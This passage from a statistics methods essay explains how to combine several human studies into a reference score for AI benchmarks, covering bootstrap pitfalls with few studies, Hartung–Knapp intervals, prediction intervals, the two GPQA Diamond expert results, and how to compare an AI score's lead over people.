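Here t is a random number from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so 24 for Study C and 29 for Study D. This raises the half-width of the four-study interval from 2.03 to about 2.09, but the interval still rounds to 69.7 to 73.8.

The change is larger for very small studies. If Study C had reported the same mean and SE from only five people, 95% of its normal draws would fall within 3.9 points of 81, while 95% of its t draws would fall within 5.6 points. The four-study interval would grow from ±2.0 to about ±2.2. Since t draws are no harder to program and make almost no difference in large studies, a researcher might as well use them for every study that reports only a mean and SE.

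Resampling has a similar weakness in small studies. A bootstrap SE for a mean is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), because it is based on variation around the sample's own mean, and the sample's scores lie closer to that mean than to the population mean. The shortfall is about 1% for Study B's 40 participants. For the 10 half hours of basic cable, the bootstrap SE was 0.416 minutes and the usual formula gave 0.441, a difference of 6%.

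Adding more studies doesn't fix this. Hesterberg gives the example of a UK Department of Work and Pensions survey on welfare cheating, which divided the population into many groups and sampled two people from each. The bootstrap SE would have been about 29% too small (a factor of √(1/2)), however many groups there were. Likewise, if a human reference combined 20 studies of five people each, its bootstrap SE would be about 11% too small.

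One remedy is to draw n − 1 people instead of n, so 39 from Study B. Another is to leave out one randomly chosen person in each replicate and draw n people from the rest. Both give the right SE for a mean. Hesterberg also suggests that for the smallest samples it may be better to assume a distribution than to resample. By that reasoning, a study with five individual records should get the same t draws as a summary-only study.

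### Scores near 0% or 100%

Draws from a normal distribution can exceed the maximum possible test score. If a study reports a mean of 98% and an SE of 1.5 percentage points, 100% is 1.33 SEs above the mean, so about 9% of draws exceed it.

Discarding the impossible draws and trying again seems a natural solution, but it removes only high values. The remaining draws average 97.7 instead of 98, and their SD falls from 1.5 to 1.3. A better approach is to draw from a distribution that stays between 0 and 1. The beta distribution does this, and its two parameters, α and β, follow from the published mean m and the SE, both written as fractions:

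ν = m(1 − m)/SE² − 1, α = mν, β = (1 − m)ν

For a mean of 0.98 and an SE of 0.015, ν is 86.1, α is 84.4 and β is 1.7.

The other common choice is the logit scale, which converts a score m to ln(m/(1 − m)). The logit can take any value, so any normal draw converts back to a score between 0 and 1. Hesterberg describes the same approach with logarithms for measurements that can't be negative, such as times. The SE on the logit scale is approximately SE/(m(1 − m)), which is 0.77 in this example.

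| How the mean is drawn | Average of the draws | SD of the draws | Middle 95% of the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.0 | 1.5 | 95.1 to 100.9 |
| Normal, with draws above 100 replaced | 97.7 | 1.3 | 95.0 to 99.8 |
| Beta | 98.0 | 1.5 | 94.2 to 99.8 |
| Normal on the logit scale | 97.4 | 2.2 | 91.6 to 99.5 |

We would use the beta distribution because it keeps both the published mean and SE. The approximate SE on the logit scale works well when the mean is near 50%, but poorly when it is this close to 100%, where it makes the draws too spread out and lowers their average by 0.6 percentage points.

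Both the beta and logit draws reach further below 98 than above it, which is reasonable because a few weak participants determine most of the spread near the top of the scale. If a team happens to recruit none of them, its mean will be too high and its SE too small, so the true mean is more likely to be far below the published one than far above it. Hesterberg also warns that averages of very skewed data approach a normal distribution slowly. For one moderately skewed distribution, he calculates that the standard 95% interval needs about 5,000 observations before its error rate on each side is within 10% of the intended 2.5%.

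These choices matter less once the study is part of an average. If Study C had a mean of 98 and an SE of 1.5, switching from normal to beta draws would move each end of the four-study interval by less than 0.1 points. The choices matter more if most of the studies have means near the limit, or if the researcher also reports an interval for each study.

None of these methods works if everyone in a study got a perfect score, because the SE is then 0 and every draw is the same, even though the true mean may be below 100%. If 20 people attempt one pass-or-fail question and all of them pass, a standard 95% interval for the true pass rate extends down to 83%. The researcher has to base the draws on an interval of this kind instead of the SE.

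### Simulated participants

Another way to include Studies C and D is to simulate participants for them. A program could draw 25 scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 81 and an SD of 10 and treat them as Study C's records. Whether this works depends on when the program draws the scores.

Simulating 25 new people in every replicate gives an average that varies with an SD of 10/√25, or 2. Drawing Study C's mean directly gives the same SD, so the two methods are equivalent and the direct draw is simpler.

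Creating the people once and then resampling them is a mistake. The 25 invented scores won't average exactly 81. If they average 83, every replicate will start from a study mean 2 points too high, and the center of the four-study interval will be half a point too high. More replicates won't help, because they will all use the same invented people.

If a program does this for both C and D, the offset in the four-study average has an SD of √(2² + 3²)/4, or 0.9 points. Two researchers who ran the same program with different random numbers would get centers about a point apart on average. The interval would still be about ±2.0 because its width doesn't account for the offset, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true average only about 86% of the time.

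Rescaling the invented scores removes the offset. Papadimitropoulou and colleagues call the result "pseudo" individual data and create it in three steps:

1. Generate n starting values, y.
2. Calculate their mean and SD.
3. Replace each value with: published mean + published SD × (y − mean of the starting values)/(SD of the starting values).

The new scores have exactly the published mean and SD. Papadimitropoulou and colleagues tested this by simulating trials, reducing them to summaries and building pseudo data from those summaries. In every run, the pseudo data gave exactly the same results as the original data.

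They point out that the starting values can be anything, for example a single 1 followed by zeros. For Study C, those values would produce one participant who scored 129% and 24 who scored 79%, which gives the published mean of 81 and SD of 10. These artificial scores are harmless in the statistical models they use, because the results depend only on the means, SDs and sample sizes.

The choice of starting values matters here because a bootstrap also depends on the shape of the data. About 36% of replicates would leave out the participant with 129% and give a mean of exactly 79. The others would give 81, 83, 85 and so on. The SD of these means would be about right, but the percentiles would be distorted. A researcher resampling pseudo data should therefore start from normally distributed values. Even then, the resampled means have an SD of 1.96 instead of 2, because a bootstrap underestimates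 this SD in small samples.

Each study should also get only as many invented participants as it tested. With 1,000 each for Studies C and D, the four-study interval would shrink to about ±1.05, almost as narrow as if the means of C and D were fixed. Hesterberg says that drawing samples larger than the original is useful for planning a study, because it estimates how precise a larger study would be. He warns against reporting the result as a real interval, since it implies more precision than the data provide.

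Simulated participants are more useful when a researcher wants to know how a result depends on a characteristic such as age. Yamaguchi, Sakamoto and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-analysis of a continuous outcome combining individual patient data and aggregate data*, estimated how a treatment's effect varied with patients' characteristics. They simulated patients for medical trials that had published only summaries and analyzed them together with real patients from other trials. In a test with one trial that had individual data and nine that didn't, their estimates had almost no bias as long as the real records covered at least 10% of all patients. The method requires the treatment effect to be the same in every trial. A human reference that uses only the mean of each study doesn't need a method this elaborate.

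### Precedents in medicine and AI research

Medical researchers have combined individual and summary data for decades. One review of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had individual records for 4,930 patients in 20 studies but only summaries for 1,703 patients in seven others. *Meta-analysis of continuous outcomes combining individual patient data and aggregate data* (Riley, Lambert and colleagues, 2008) mentions this review and explains two general methods for combining the two kinds of data.

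The simpler and more common method is to calculate an estimate and its variance from each study's records, where these are available, and then combine them with the published estimates and variances of the other studies. For the four-study example with equal weights, this is the same as the formula that gave an SE of 1.04.

The other method analyzes all the studies in one statistical model. Each study with individual data contributes all its patients, while each summary-only study contributes a single imaginary patient whose result is the study's published estimate. The model takes the variance of that result from the publication instead of estimating it. The parametric draws for Studies C and D use the same idea, since each study contributes one number that varies as much as its published SE implies.

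Riley and colleagues also explain that dropping the summary-only studies biases the analysis if teams that withhold their data tend to have different results from teams that share it. In the example, Studies A and B alone average 68, with an interval of 66.0 to 70.0. This interval is as wide as the one for all four studies, but its center is almost 4 points lower.

No published comparison between AI and people seems to combine resampled participants and drawn means in exactly this way. The procedure applies standard statistics to a new problem, and the two closest examples in AI research each include only part of it.

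Liu and colleagues used parametric draws for human results in *HumanStudy-Bench*, their benchmark of simulated participants. One of its scores measures how closely the agents' effect sizes match the human ones. A perfect match scores 1, and the best agent scored 0.265. Chance in the human experiments could have caused part of that gap, so the team calculated how well a second group of people would have matched the first.

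For each of the 43 findings with a usable published effect size, they drew two values from a normal distribution with the published effect as its mean and a standard error based on the original sample size, as if two teams had run the same experiment. They then compared the two sets of 43 values, repeated the process 1,000 times and got an average score of 0.928. The best agent reached about 29% of what people could be expected to achieve, compared with 27% if they had treated the human results as exact, so chance in the human data explains very little of the gap. The draws cover different tasks, and all of the human data are summaries, so there was nothing to resample.

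In *CogBattery*, Hou and colleagues had individual records for most tasks but held the human means fixed. They computed intervals for the difference between models and people by resampling whole families of related models 5,000 times. These intervals, which they label descriptive, show how much the result depends on which models they tested, but not how much it might change with different human participants.

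Leaving out the human SE probably matters little for many of their results. On a memory task, models wrongly reported a match 25.7 percentage points more often than people did, with an interval of 15.9 to 34.1. A human SE of 1 point would widen that interval by only about 2%. But on a task about remembering who said what, the interval for one difference between models and people was 3.8 to 6.2 points. A human SE of 1 point would nearly double the width of that interval, making it roughly 3 to 7.5 points.

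## Differences between studies and what the interval should cover

The interval of 69.7 to 73.8 around the equal-study average of 71.75 reflects only chance differences in who took part. If four other teams had run the studies, the average could have differed by much more, since the existing study means range from 62 to 81.

### Two quantities with the same estimate

The earlier model, mᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ, splits each study's mean into the average across studies of this kind (μ), the study's own deviation from it (uᵢ) and sampling error (eᵢ). A researcher can use the four means to estimate either of two quantities.

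One is the average true mean of these four studies, μ + (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/4. If every team tested an unlimited number of people, the errors eᵢ would disappear and the average of the four results would equal this quantity. An interval for it only has to allow for the sampling of participants.

The other is μ, the average over all the similar studies that teams might have run. Even unlimited testing by these four teams wouldn't reveal μ, because their four values of uᵢ are unlikely to cancel out exactly. An interval for μ therefore also has to allow for variation between studies. The estimate is 71.75 in both cases, but its variance is 1.08 for the average of these four studies and 1.08 + τ²/4 for μ, where τ² is the between-study variance.

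Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, give a real example from genetics. Six studies measured how blood pressure changes with each copy of a gene variant. The average for the six populations was a fall of 0.45 millimeters of mercury, with an SE of 0.09. The estimate for a wider set of populations was a fall of 0.44, with an SE of 0.14. The variance more than doubled, roughly as if the researchers had lost half their participants.

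The wider set of studies is partly hypothetical. As Rice and his coauthors explain, μ is the expected result of a new study if the existing studies are a simple random sample of possible studies. Nobody samples human studies this way. If all four teams recruited online, μ is at best the average over online studies, and we can't calculate from these four means how much the results would have differed with laboratory volunteers. An interval for μ allows for differences like those among the studies at hand, but not for a bias they all share.

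The choice of interval depends on the claim. The narrower interval is enough to support the statement that people in these four studies averaged about 72%. A researcher who wants to say that people average about 72% on this test needs the wider one, because readers will expect that claim to hold for people other teams might have tested.

### An interval from the four means

The simplest interval for μ uses nothing but the study means. The four means differ from 71.75 by −9.75, 2.25, 9.25 and −1.75. The squares of these differences add up to 188.75, so:

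SD of the study means = √(188.75/3) = 7.9

SE of the average = 7.9/√4 = 4.0

95% interval = 71.75 ± 3.18 × 4.0 = 59.1 to 84.4

The multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96 because the SD comes from only four numbers. It comes from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies (here 4).

This calculation doesn't use the studies' published SEs, because the spread of the means already reflects both the sampling of people and the differences between studies. It therefore works for papers that report a mean without any measure of uncertainty. It also doesn't need individual records from Studies A and B, except to rescore them by common rules. The squared SE of the average is 15.7, of which sampling people accounts for 1.1 and differences between studies for about 14.6.

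The resulting interval is about six times as wide as the one for these four studies. Testing more people in each study would hardly narrow it. Even if sampling error disappeared, the SE would fall only from 4.0 to about 3.8. Adding more studies would narrow it much more. With ten studies and the same SD of 7.9, the interval would be 71.75 ± 5.7.

### Resampling whole studies

A study-level bootstrap seems to avoid the need for the t distribution. It works like the participant bootstrap but redraws whole studies instead of people. One draw might be A, A, C and D, with a mean of (62 + 62 + 81 + 70)/4 = 68.75.

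In the example, the interval runs from about 65.0 to 78.5, little more than half as wide as the t interval. Running more replicates doesn't help, because four studies allow only 35 combinations when order doesn't matter.

Part of the shortfall is the same small-sample error that affects the participant bootstrap. The variance is too small by a factor of (k − 1)/k, so multiplying it by k/(k − 1), here 4/3, corrects the error. The SE rises from 3.4 to 4.0, and the interval becomes 64.0 to 79.5.

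That is still much narrower than 59.1 to 84.4, because the correction fixes the average size of the variance but not the tails. The SD of four study means is a rough estimate. When the four studies happen to agree closely, the SD is too small, and the interval can miss μ even when its center is close to μ. The multiplier of 3.18 allows for this, but rescaling the bootstrap variance doesn't.

The uncorrected bootstrap also never produces an average below 62 or above 81. If each study mean is equally likely to fall above or below μ, all four fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, and then no resampled average can reach μ. Even an interval from the lowest study mean to the highest would therefore contain μ only 87.5% of the time.

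The table shows how the problem changes with the number of studies. The coverage figures are for intervals that extend 1.96 uncorrected bootstrap SEs on each side. They assume that the study means are normally distributed with equal variances. The last column assumes an SD of 7.9.

| Number of studies | Possible combinations | Actual coverage of a "95%" bootstrap interval | Multiplier from the t distribution | Half-width of the t interval |
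|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 60% | 12.7 | ±71 |
| 3 | 10 | 75% | 4.3 | ±20 |
| 4 | 35 | 81% | 3.2 | ±12.6 |
| 6 | 462 | 87% | 2.6 | ±8.3 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 90% | 2.3 | ±5.7 |

Economists have the same difficulty with data from a few states or schools. They often use the wild cluster bootstrap, which Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed in 2008. To apply it to the study means and test whether μ could be 50, a researcher subtracts 50 from each mean, which gives 12, 24, 31 and 20. A computer then repeatedly gives each difference a random sign and counts how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the original one.

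With four studies there are only 16 patterns of signs, and two of them, all positive and all negative, always match the original average. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2 in 16, or 12.5%, so the test can't reject any value of μ at the 5% level, including 0, and a 95% interval from this method would extend infinitely in both directions. The test needs at least six studies to get a p-value below 5%, since the minimum is then 2 in 64. The t interval avoids this limit only by assuming that study means roughly follow a bell curve, which we can't confirm with only four studies.

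### Resampling studies and then people

A two-stage bootstrap counts the sampling of people twice. It first draws four studies with replacement, then redraws the participants of each chosen study, or draws a new mean from the published SE if the study has no individual records.

Study C's mean of 81 is its true mean plus whatever error came from testing 25 particular people. The same applies to the other studies, so the spread between the four observed means already contains sampling error. Resampling the studies reproduces that spread. Redrawing each mean then adds a second error of the same size:

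variance after resampling studies (with the k/(k − 1) correction) ≈ (τ² + average SE²)/k

variance after also redrawing each mean ≈ (τ² + 2 × average SE²)/k

In the example, the second stage raises the corrected SE only from 4.0 to 4.1 because the studies differ so much. The average squared SE is 4.3, compared with 62.9 for the variance of the study means. Without the correction, the two-stage SE is 3.6, since the extra error from the second stage makes up for some of the missing variance. The two mistakes are unrelated and offset each other only by chance, so this is not evidence that the method works.

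Double counting matters much more if the true means hardly differ. Suppose four studies have the same true mean and each has an SE of 4. The correct SE of their average is 2, but redrawing the means after a corrected study-level bootstrap raises the estimate to 2.8.

A parametric bootstrap avoids the problem by simulating each study once. *Bootstrapping with Meta-Analytic Models*, a guide to the meta-analysis package metafor, demonstrates this with nine trials of diuretics for preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication. The program estimates μ and τ², then draws a result for each trial from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ² + SEᵢ². Differences between studies and sampling error each enter once, because the estimate of τ² excludes sampling error.

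The guide also resamples whole trials, which gives an interval from −0.94 to −0.12 on a scale where zero means no effect. The parametric bootstrap's percentile interval, −0.96 to −0.08, also excludes zero. The Hartung–Knapp method, which uses a t distribution, gives −1.07 to 0.04. So even with nine studies instead of four, a researcher using resampling would conclude that diuretics work, while the Hartung–Knapp interval leaves some doubt. Avoiding double counting therefore doesn't solve the problem of having few studies.

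Van den Noortgate and Onghena (2005), in *Parametric and nonparametric bootstrap methods for meta-analysis*, compared two parametric and two nonparametric bootstraps in simulations. They found that both parametric methods and one of the nonparametric ones generally did better than ordinary maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting the model. They recommend using one of these three without the bootstrap's bias correction, because the correction reduced bias but also reduced precision. Their comparison supports the bootstrap as an improvement on maximum likelihood, which relies on large samples, but it doesn't show that the bootstrap works with only four studies.

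### How uncertain the between-study variance is

The interval from the four means didn't require a separate estimate of τ², but many methods do. One estimator subtracts the average squared SE from the variance of the study means:

τ² = 62.9 − 4.3 = 58.6

The DerSimonian–Laird method gives 95.6 for the same data. The between-study SD is thus 7.7 by one method and 9.8 by the other.

The estimates differ because of Study A. The DerSimonian–Laird method measures each study's distance from the precision-weighted average of 66.1, which depends mostly on Study A. Study C is 15 points from that average but only 9 from the equal-study average. Without Study A, the two methods nearly agree, at 25.5 and 23.3, but both estimates fall by more than half.

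Uncertainty in the estimate of τ² is a bigger problem than the choice of estimator. If study means follow a bell curve, an observed SD of 7.9 from four studies is compatible with a true SD anywhere from 4.5 to about 30. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* points out that standard methods estimate τ² and then calculate the interval as if that estimate were exact.

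An estimate of zero for τ², the variance between studies, does not prove that the studies agree. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, reanalyzed three studies of a gene variant and childhood arthritis. Three estimators all estimated τ² as zero, but its 95% interval extended to a value at which differences between studies would account for 90% of the total variation. A researcher who took the zero literally would have used an interval for the effect that made no allowance for differences between studies.

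### The Hartung–Knapp interval

Hartung and Knapp, and independently Sidik and Jonkman, proposed an interval that depends less on the estimate of τ². It starts with the random-effects weights wᵢ = 1/(τ² + SEᵢ²) and the resulting weighted average, M. It then compares the actual spread of the study means with the spread that the weights imply:

q = Σwᵢ(mᵢ − M)²/(k − 1)

95% interval = M ± t × √(q/Σwᵢ)

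If the estimate of τ² is about right, q is close to 1. If the estimate is too high, 1/Σwᵢ is too large, but a small q offsets this. When all the studies have the same SE, τ² cancels out and the result is the ordinary t interval for the study means.

With the DerSimonian–Laird estimate for the example, M is 71.7 and q is 0.64, so the SE falls from 5.0 to 4.0. The interval is 58.9 to 84.4, almost the same as the t interval of 59.1 to 84.4. The table shows what happens with each estimate of τ²:

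| Method | Interval with τ² = 58.6 | Interval with τ² = 95.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random effects (1.96 SEs) | 63.9 to 79.4 | 61.9 to 81.5 |
| Hartung–Knapp | 58.8 to 84.5 | 58.9 to 84.4 |
| Modified Hartung–Knapp | 58.8 to 84.5 | 55.8 to 87.6 |

The modified version never lets q fall below 1. Without this limit, the interval can be far too short when studies agree by chance. Suppose three studies have means of 70, 70.5 and 71, each with an SE of 3. The Hartung–Knapp interval is 70.5 ± 1.2, even though chance in who took part alone requires ±3.4. The modified version gives 70.5 ± 7.5.

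IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, tested the original version of the Hartung–Knapp method in simulations of 2 to 20 medical trials. A 95% interval should miss the true value 5% of the time. With four equally large trials whose true results differed, standard random-effects intervals missed it 5.6% to 14.2% of the time, and Hartung–Knapp intervals 4.5% to 5.5%. With one trial ten times as large as the other three, standard intervals missed it 12.6% to 17.3% of the time, and Hartung–Knapp intervals 5.9% to 10.5%.

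They also applied both methods to 689 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews. The standard method found a statistically significant effect in 315, but 79 of those effects were no longer significant with Hartung–Knapp. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, now recommends Hartung–Knapp as the main method, especially when the studies' true results differ.

IntHout and colleagues advise extra caution with five or fewer studies of very unequal size, as in the four-study example. The concern is smaller here than the sample sizes suggest, because how informative each study is depends on the total variance of its mean, τ² + SEᵢ². With τ² at 58.6, this variance ranges only from 59 for Study A to 68 for Study D. Error rates in the simulations were highest when differences between studies were moderate and a large trial was therefore much more informative than a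 small one.

Röver and colleagues recommend the modified Hartung–Knapp method when there are few studies and their standard errors differ, although its intervals tend to be too wide. Jackson, Law and colleagues (*The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, 2017) accept Hartung–Knapp as a possible replacement for the standard method but suggest reporting more conventional results alongside it. For averages that weight studies equally, we would use the plain t interval from the study means, which is easier to explain and gives practically the same answer. If that interval is narrower than the one that accounts only for sampling people, the researcher should use the modified method.

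### What another team might find

An interval for μ is often misread as the range in which most studies should fall. For that, a researcher needs a prediction interval, which allows for the new study's own deviation from μ as well as the uncertainty about μ:

95% prediction interval = 71.75 ± 3.18 × 7.9 × √(1 + 1/4) = 43.5 to 100

We would expect a fifth study of about the same precision to have a mean between roughly 43 and 100, a range so wide that it gives almost no guidance. Much of the width comes from having so few studies. If the SD of 7.9 were known exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the range would be 54 to 89.

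The exact limits depend on convention. Some statisticians use the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 4.30 for four studies. With τ² at 58.6, the range for a new study's true mean is about 35 to 109, and the upper limit is beyond the end of the scale.

Adding studies narrows the interval for μ much more than the prediction interval. With 100 studies and the same SD, the interval for μ would be ±1.6 points, but the prediction interval would still be ±16, because results would vary between studies. A precise human reference therefore doesn't guarantee that the next team to test people will get a similar result.

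Prediction also requires assuming that new studies will resemble the old ones, for example by treating all of them as draws from one distribution. The interval for these four studies doesn't need that assumption. Rice and his coauthors point out that results from a fixed set of studies, taken alone, imply nothing about any other study. They also warn that summary statistics generally can't support reliable predictions for individuals. A range for study means doesn't show how widely individual scores vary, and in Study A alone those scores had an SD of 16.

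### Two results for experts on GPQA Diamond

The difficulties are greatest when there are only two studies, as is the case for some well-known benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two expert scores, 81.2% from people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field and 69.7% from experts OpenAI recruited.

The average of the two scores is 75.45%. Their SD is 8.1, about the same as in the four-study example, and the SE of the average is 5.75. With two studies, however, the multiplier is 12.7:

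95% interval = 75.45 ± 12.7 × 5.75 = 2.4% to 148.5%

The interval is 146 points wide on a 100-point scale. Converting the scores to the logit scale first keeps the limits between 0% and 100%, but they are still about 5% and 99%. The calculation is correct, and the interval is this wide because a single difference between two results gives very little information about how much such results vary. If the scores had been 75% and 76%, the same formula would have given ±6.4 points, even though two studies can easily agree that closely by chance.

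A study-level bootstrap would give a more reassuring but less reliable interval. Resampling the two results can produce only three averages, 69.7%, 75.45% and 81.2%, so the 95% interval is 69.7% to 81.2%. If the two results are independent and each is equally likely to fall above or below μ, an interval built this way contains μ only half the time.

Röver and colleagues found no good general method for combining two studies. Hartung–Knapp intervals miss the true value too often when the studies' standard errors are unequal, and modified Hartung–Knapp intervals are so wide that they almost never miss it. The researchers say statisticians have regarded the problem as "effectively unsolved", and note that most meta-analyses in Cochrane's database contain only two or three studies.

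### What to report when studies are few

When there are only two or three studies, reporting their results separately is often best. For GPQA Diamond, "experts scored 69.7% in one study and 81.2% in another" is more informative than an average of 75% with an interval covering almost every possible score. Readers can see that the results disagree and can check who took part in each study.

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) handled a similar problem this way in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, although they compared effects on different tasks instead of human means on one task. They measured how labeling a text B instead of A changed the probability that an AI judge called Jev would choose it. The B label raised that probability by 3.9 percentage points for humor, but lowered it by 1.6 points for helpfulness and 0.5 for summaries. Each estimate was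 precise to within about 0.2 points. The modified Hartung–Knapp average was 0.57 points, with an interval of −6.60 to 7.75, so they emphasized the separate results.

Telling Jev that most readers had preferred a text had a similar effect on all three tasks, between 12.7 and 13.7 points. The combined estimate was 13.35, with an interval of 12.04 to 14.65. So a few results can give a useful interval, but only if they agree, and with three results some of that agreement may be luck.

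Reporting each study separately has drawbacks. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* argues that declining to combine studies doesn't make their differences go away, and that describing them in words can be more subjective than a calculation. Separate results can also be cited selectively. If a model scores 75%, its developer could mention only the human result of 69.7%, and a critic only the human result of 81.2%. Publishing every result in one table, with each study's participants and conditions, limits such selective reporting.

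Another option is to bring in outside information about how much studies usually differ. Röver and colleagues suggest this for very small collections. Suppose a researcher had human results from many similar science tests, and study means on the same test typically had an SD of about 8 points. The researcher could use that figure for GPQA Diamond with a multiplier of 1.96, because it would no longer depend on two numbers:

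| Assumed SD of study means | 95% interval for experts on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| 4 | 69.9% to 81.0% |
| 8 | 64.4% to 86.5% |
| 12 | 58.8% to 92.1% |

These intervals are usable, but the outside figure now determines their width. A Bayesian analysis is more careful because it gives each possible SD a probability in advance, then updates those probabilities with the data. With two studies the data barely change them, so the researcher should justify the starting assumptions, fix them before seeing any AI score, and also report the result under different assumptions. The approach is most convincing when the outside studies tested similar people on similar tasks. We know of no collection of human baselines large enough to provide such figures for AI benchmarks in general.

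The remaining option is to make a claim only about the average of the studies at hand. This also works with two studies, provided that each has an SE. The Policy Lab's list gives no SEs for the GPQA Diamond scores, so a researcher would have to get them from the original sources.

Some statisticians object to this narrower target. Stevens (2026) argues in *The applicability to systematic reviews* that if studies are weighted by precision, nobody can say which population the average describes until the studies and their variances are known. Stevens adds that the usual confidence intervals ignore this. Equal weights partly answer the objection because they don't depend on the variances, but the population the average describes still depends on which studies the search finds.

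Rice and colleagues argue that an unweighted average is unlikely to be a good choice in practice, because it gives extra influence to studies that represent a small part of the overall population or have weaker designs. This argument is strong if the aim is to describe the combined population behind the four studies. It is weaker if the aim is to estimate μ and the studies differ a great deal, because each study then provides roughly equal information about how such studies turn out.

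The best reason for weighting the studies equally applies to μ, but the narrow interval applies only to these four studies. For the example, we would therefore report 71.75 with the interval of 59.1 to 84.4 as the main result, and give 69.7 to 73.8 as the uncertainty from sampling participants alone. A paper that prints only the narrower interval should state next to it that it covers only these four studies.

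## Comparing an AI score with the combined human reference

The AI system in the four-study example scored 76, which is 4.25 points above the equal-study average of 71.75. Both figures are uncertain, so a researcher needs an interval for the difference, not just an interval for each score, to judge how the system compares.

### An interval for the lead

The bootstrap for the human reference can be extended to estimate the AI system's lead. After calculating the human average in each replicate, the computer draws an AI score from a normal distribution with a mean of 76 and an SD of 1.5, the system's standard error (SE), and subtracts the human average from it. For example, an AI score of 74.9 and a human average of 71.2 give a lead of 3.7. The middle 95% of the leads from all replicates forms the interval.

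If chance errors in the AI score are independent of those in the human scores, a formula gives nearly the same answer:

SE of the lead = √(1.5² + 1.04²) = 1.82

95% interval = 4.25 ± 1.96 × 1.82 = 0.7 to 7.8

The system therefore probably scores above the average of these four studies, though perhaps by less than a point. About two thirds of the variance in the difference comes from the AI score, so further testing of the system would narrow the interval more than recruiting more people would. If the AI score had a standard error of 0.75, the interval would be 1.7 to 6.8.

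The common shortcut of checking whether the AI score of 76 lies outside the human interval of 69.7 to 73.8 ignores the uncertainty in the AI score. The lead it implies, 2.2 to 6.3 points, is therefore too precise.

### Why checking for overlap misleads

Another shortcut, checking whether the two intervals overlap, would mislead many readers into concluding that the scores don't differ. The AI system's interval, 73.1 to 78.9, overlaps slightly with the human one, but the interval for the system's lead excludes zero. If the system and the human reference were truly equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

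The two intervals stop overlapping only when the lead exceeds the sum of their half-widths, 2.9 + 2.0, or about 5.0 points. The half-width of the lead's own interval is √(2.9² + 2.0²), or 3.6 points. Any lead between 3.6 and 5.0 points therefore fails the overlap check even though its own interval excludes zero. The check is too strict because it requires the AI to lead even if its score is near the bottom of its range and the human average is near the top of its range, a combination that rarely happens.

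Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. Scientists often misinterpret such overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority wrongly took two overlapping error bars on a chart to mean that the methods were equivalent.

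When the 95% intervals of two independent scores don't overlap, that does indicate a difference at the 5% level. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI models reproduce individual people's reasoning, claims a gap on one task because the best model's upper limit is 72.7 and the human lower limit is 80.9. It makes no such claim for another task, where the intervals overlap. It also warns that its human interval comes from 13 people who repeated the test after 14 days, and so measures how consistent people are with themselves. The model intervals measure something else, so comparisons between the two are less clear.

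### Variation between runs and between questions

The AI system's SE means different things depending on how the researcher calculated it. Suppose the system took a 50-question test 10 times, and its scores had an SD of 4.7 points across runs. The SE of its average score is 4.7/√10, or about 1.5 points. This SE covers randomness in the system's answers but not uncertainty from the choice of questions, since every run used the same 50.

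Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data variance comes from questions differing in difficulty, so another equally good set might have given a higher or lower score. Running the model more times reduces only the prediction variance. Wang notes that researchers usually can't measure prediction variance in people, because people remember their earlier thoughts. In human data, luck on a single attempt is part of the SD between participants.

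In the example, if every answer is scored as either right or wrong, the total variance of one answer is 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.182. The SD of 4.7 points between runs implies that 0.112 of this is prediction variance, which leaves 0.070 for differences between questions. The choice of questions therefore adds an SE of √(0.070/50), or about 3.7 points, however many times the system takes the test.

Whether to include those 3.7 points depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It analyzes 22 language models and finds that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. An SE of 1.5 is adequate for the claim that the system beat people on these 50 questions, but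 it is much too small for a claim about similar questions in general.

An SE estimated from only 10 runs is uncertain, so draws for the AI score should come from a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, as they would for a small study that reports only summary results. This widens the interval for the lead from 0.7–7.8 to about 0.3–8.2.

### Resampling people and questions together

When people and an AI system answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores, so part of its effect cancels out in the difference between them. To capture this, the computer has to draw one set of questions in each replicate and use it for every participant and the AI system. Drawing separate sets would treat people and the AI system as if they had taken different tests.

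The gain from pairing can be large when two test-takers find the same questions hard. Wang calculates that for two language models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired analysis, but only 2 to 4 points in a paired analysis of scores averaged over many runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired analysis, and advises against normal-approximation intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

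For a lead over people, the variance due to the choice of questions is:

(V₁ + V₂ − 2r√(V₁V₂))/number of questions

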